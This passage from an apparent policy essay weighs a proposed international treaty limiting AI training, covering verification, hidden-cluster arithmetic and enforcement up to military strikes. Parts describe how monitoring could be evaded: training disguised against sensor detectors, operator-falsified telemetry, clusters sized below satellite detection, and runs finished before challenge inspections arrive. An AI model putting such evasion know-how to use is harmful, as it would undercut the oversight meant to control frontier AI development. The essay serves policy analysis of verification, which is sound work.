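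Others worry about the agency's power. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball calls a licensing regime within one country "too deep a concentration of power" over such a widely used technology, and expects both the industry and its opponents to pressure the regulator. The objection is stronger against the MIRI draft. A Brazilian university would need written permission from both Washington and Beijing to train a Portuguese-language model with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, although Brazil would have no vote. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a well-funded university laboratory already has about 16 H100s' worth of chips, enough to complete that run in 15 days.

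Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agency could abuse its power, and suggest narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. They argue that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its builders might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology on Earth. This argument is strong if superintelligence is close and its builders can control it. If it is far off, the agency's power is a certain drawback accepted to avert a remote danger. Raising the Monitored Threshold for countries without a seat on the council, or giving those countries a right of appeal, would reduce the problem at little risk.

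The remaining doubt is whether superintelligence is near or can even be defined. The presumption in Article II means inspectors do not have to recognise a superintelligence, whereas the criteria in the American Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require them to. But the presumption also means the treaty forbids many models that nobody considers superintelligent. The paper cites independent experts whose median forecasts for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. It adds that no reliable method exists for predicting when a dangerous ability will appear, and that chips become harder to track the longer governments wait.

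Uncertainty about the date is a good reason to set up the treaty's institutions and procedures early, but a weaker reason to set the limit at 10^24 immediately. Negotiators could allow for this by combining the designs. Members would begin with auditable duties and advance notice of large training runs. A protocol would contain the cap, its yearly reduction and the warning signs that would bring the cap into force. The two governments would have to agree on those numbers before either knew whose developer would reach the limit first.

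## Verifying a treaty and answering breaches

Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a cap on training unless it can tell whether the other is keeping to it. Inspectors would need to know who holds the chips, where they are, what they are computing and what research people are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this into two tasks, confirming that a country's declared computing is what the country claims and confirming that it has no undeclared computing. The second task is harder, because a country can open every declared data centre to inspectors and still run a secret one.

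### Counting and locating the chips

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, each country has 120 days to move every set of AI chips above the limit of 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers. The country must then update the register at least every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead.

Because owners may lie, inspectors would compare the register with sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Part of the difficulty is smuggling, and Scher and colleagues believe smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

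New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes placing inspectors and cameras in chip plants and keeping custody records for components along the supply chain. The techniques exist, but the host governments have to agree to them. Taiwan is a special case because China does not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects even though Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

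A location check can show whether a chip has stayed where its owner says it is. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its cryptographic key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 km away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how several servers can narrow down the area, though locating chips near a border requires greater accuracy. Manufacturers could add the check through a firmware update, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The Chip Security Act, an American bill that would require location checks on exported chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. Such checks would work best against smugglers, because a state that controls the chips can refuse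 the update or keep them offline.

### Finding hidden data centres

Inspectors' chances of finding a hidden site depend mostly on its size. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a modest building. At 1,000 chips, the coolers resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. They warn that this is a single public study and that intelligence agencies may do better, but they also say nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

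Electricity records can help locate data centres if the utility cooperates, although smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. Inspectors will recognise a data centre immediately once inside, but choosing which building to inspect is difficult because the world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites) in each country per year, so inspectors would need good tips.

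### Checking what the chips compute

The draft lets people run existing models but forbids large training runs, so inspectors have to distinguish between the two. One approach is to slow the connections between chips. Scher and colleagues say that training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than running a model, so a data centre with slow connections could run models for users but could hardly train a large one. A new training method could make this restriction less effective.

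Another approach uses sensors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses the readings that chips already give of their own activity, and includes 59 disguised training workloads. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports that this method's accuracy averages 98.2% across 20 kinds of disguise but is only 42.6% for the hardest. A more basic weakness is that the operator's own software delivers the readings and could falsify them.

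Gargiulo and Kulp clamped an external probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five seconds of recording, their program distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. A detector that had not been trained on the disguise being tested caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth 48% to 88% of the time, or at least 98% of the time with an extra rule. These are good results, but they come from one chip and models of up to 21 billion parameters, while a frontier training run uses thousands of chips at once.

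Inspectors could also meter the power draw of a whole data centre. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm of training in simulated data on this power draw. Some other loads can produce a similar rhythm.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) starts from the fact that every operation uses energy, so total energy use limits total computing. Inspectors could subtract the declared work from that limit to see how much computing might be undeclared. In a large data centre, even a small error could hide a lot of computing. If the estimate for a site with 10,000 H100s could be off by 2%, the operator might divert the equivalent of 200 chips, over 12 times what the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored.

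Other methods would reveal more but are less developed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches devices that record a cluster's network traffic for later checks. A developer could also save copies of a model during training, so that inspectors can repeat a few segments and compare the results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this method. It also reports that no prototype exists for a system that requires several parties to approve a training run cryptographically before it starts. Security features inside the chips could eventually reveal the most, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take two to five years to develop, and each country would distrust chips from the other's suppliers.

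Any automatic test will also raise false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 1% of permitted work, checking 10,000 chips once will flag about 100 of them even if all are doing permitted work. An alarm is therefore a reason to look again, but poor grounds for sanctions.

### Watching people and research

Methods that rely on people need no new technology. An intelligence agency can recruit informants or intercept messages without the other country's consent. However, it may not want to reveal its sources, and other governments may then doubt the accusation that the country broke the treaty.

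The draft would protect whistleblowers by cancelling any confidentiality agreement that stops them reporting a breach and offering them and their families asylum. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no such protection. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear weapons to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

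Forbidden research is the hardest breach to detect. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are probably critical to frontier models. Inspectors could interview them, track their job changes and place resident auditors in organisations whose permitted work is close to forbidden research. METR's team at Anthropic is an early example of resident auditing, but Anthropic invited it. The draft lets a researcher's home government oversee the interviews, which would discourage frank answers. A small group testing a new method on ordinary computers might escape notice. If AI systems do more of the research, fewer people will know about a secret project.

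The table draws partly on Baker and colleagues, who consider the methods based on people closest to being ready. They expect that states could evade the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research has advanced a long way.

| Method | Readiness in late 2026 | Whose consent it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register and sales records | Works today | The declaring state and the sellers | Smuggled and resold chips |
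| Inspections of chip plants | Works today | The states with the plants | Chips already sold |
| Location checks | Close to ready | Chip makers and owners | Chips that stay offline |
| Satellite images | Works today for large sites | Nobody's | Sites below about 10,000 H100s |
| Site inspections | Works today | The state with the site | Inspectors must know where to look |
| Power sensors | Needs development | The state and the operator | Little testing at full scale |
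| Network recorders and repeated training segments | Needs development | The state and the operator | Access to secrets; undeclared sites |
| Security features in chips | Needs development | Chip makers and states | Distrust of suppliers |
| Intelligence gathering | Works today | Nobody's | Evidence that others cannot check |
| Whistleblowers | Works today | Nobody's, though protection needs a willing state | Loyal or frightened staff |
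| Interviews and resident auditors | Works today on a small scale | The state and usually the employer | Projects outside the organisations they visit |

### What a hidden cluster could do

The draft limits unmonitored chips to make an illegal training run impractically slow. The time needed to reach the training cap is the cap divided by the product of the number of chips, their speed and their utilisation (the share of top speed they achieve in practice). An H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. At 50% utilisation, 16 of them perform 1.58 × 10^16 a second, so they would need about 6.3 × 10^7 seconds, or two years, to reach the cap of 10^24 operations. With 16-bit numbers, which halve the speed, they would need four years.

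The next table still uses the faster assumption, but with ten and a hundred times as many chips. It also shows the draft's schedule for finding clusters, counted from the day the agreement takes effect.

| Chips | Cost at 2025 prices | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Draft's deadline for finding the cluster | Training possible by the deadline | Training possible in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
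| 16 | $500,000 | 731 days | None, because this size is permitted | Not applicable | 5 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 160 | $5 million | 73 days | Day 100 | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 1,600 | $50 million | 7.3 days | Day 10 | 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^25 FLOP |

If the two larger clusters start training on the first day, both pass the cap before the inspectors' deadline. If nobody finds the 1,600 chips for a year, their owner can train to 50 times the cap. That is half the computing power at which the Illinois law begins to apply, so with 2025 methods the result would probably be a capable model somewhat behind the frontier. But if training efficiency kept tripling every year, then after three years the 1,600 chips could do the equivalent of a training run at the original cap in about six and a half hours.

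The larger cluster draws about 1.6 megawatts, too little for satellites to find reliably, so the inspectors would have to combine other methods. Suppose six methods each have a 30% chance of exposing the site within a year. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one method succeeds is 88% over a year (1 − 0.7^6), but only about 4% over the 7.3 days that the run takes. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a small and loyal military unit would defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. Inspectors have a much better chance of catching the project earlier, while someone is buying chips and fitting out a building.

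### Lessons from other weapons treaties

Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Yet before the 1991 Gulf War it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, largely because its inspectors visited only the sites Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency introduced a protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. An AI agency that checked only registered data centres could miss unregistered ones in the same way.

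The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. The MIRI draft borrows the idea but requires consensus on its own council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Negotiators should copy the convention's rule, or at least deny the accused country a vote. The rule may still go unused, since no member has ever demanded a challenge inspection under the convention.

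The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak but had no right to inspect the laboratory. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States argued that inspectors would expose commercial secrets without catching cheats. Opponents of AI inspections could make the same argument.

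Large training runs are easier to check than biological research because they need rare equipment, a lot of electricity and many skilled people, and because inspectors can repeat part of a recorded computation. But a chip keeps no lasting trace of a finished training run unless someone has logged it, whereas uranium leaves particles that inspectors can find years later. The same chips can do permitted and forbidden work, and anyone with access to a finished model can copy it onto a few storage drives. As training a given model takes less equipment, checking AI will become more like checking biological research.

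### From consultation to sanctions

Under the draft, a country that suspects another of a breach first asks for an explanation. The accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The council can then order a challenge inspection, and the inspectors must get access within 24 hours. Even if the council decides at once, the process can take six days, and the 1,600-chip cluster needs just over seven days to reach the cap.

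An accused country could also refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could make refusal a breach in itself, so that other countries would not have to prove what was happening inside the building. This is a sensible rule as long as the inspectors protect unrelated military and commercial secrets. Otherwise, an innocent country may have good reasons to keep inspectors out.

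If the council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. The sanctions listed in the draft are trade restrictions, limits on assets and visa bans. An embargo on chips would hurt a country that imports them, but its existing chips could keep working for several years. Sanctions would be much weaker against the United States or China, since either can veto both the council's finding and a UN Security Council resolution. Sanctions also usually take years to change a government's behaviour, which is too long to stop a training run that lasts a week.

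### Cyber and military action

Article XII of the draft lets any member take "Protective Actions" against a country or group that is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to. These include sabotaging systems by cyberattack, seizing chips and launching military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, members must try milder measures first. The action must be necessary and proportionate, avoid civilian harm wherever practical and end when the threat does. The member taking action must also publish its reasons and may not annex territory. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

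Scher and colleagues argue that the threat of force deters cheating. A leader who wrongly believes that superintelligence would serve the country may accept sanctions to get it, but has less reason to build a data centre that others will destroy. They also argue that states already use force in this way without a treaty. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. If governments will use force anyway, writing down the conditions for it may restrain them and make the threat clearer.

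One objection to the provision is that it could lead to war between nuclear powers. If Chinese missiles hit a data centre in Texas, or American ones hit a site near Shenzhen, the country attacked would probably break its promise not to retaliate within a day. Even a cyberattack may look to the victim like the start of a wider war. Each member also decides for itself whether its evidence is credible, and it could be wrong, as the United States was in 2003 when it invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. The review afterwards could not do much to restrain the United States or China, since each would have a veto on the council.

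The draft's presumption about unauthorised training adds to this danger, because a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the size of DeepSeek's V3, could in principle justify an attack. The proportionality rule ought to prevent that, but the attacker is the first to judge what is proportionate. The provision also covers countries that never joined the agreement. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend that right to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is neither an actual nor an imminent armed attack.

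Force also works only if it comes early, because once a training run is complete, its owner can copy the model elsewhere and destroying the data centre achieves little. A country that fears a week-long run therefore has to strike within days, on whatever evidence it has. Governments may also be less willing to fill in the declared register honestly if it can serve as a list of targets.

The deterrence argument is strongest against a small country or a private group that cannot hit back, and weakest between the United States and China, whose compliance matters most. For them, a treaty needs a step between sanctions and force. The draft already requires a declared facility to switch off its chips when inspectors cannot verify how the chips are being used. Negotiators could extend this rule to suspected sites, requiring the power to be off within 24 hours, with inspectors at the entrance. If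 the suspicion proved false, the accused country would lose a few days of computing.
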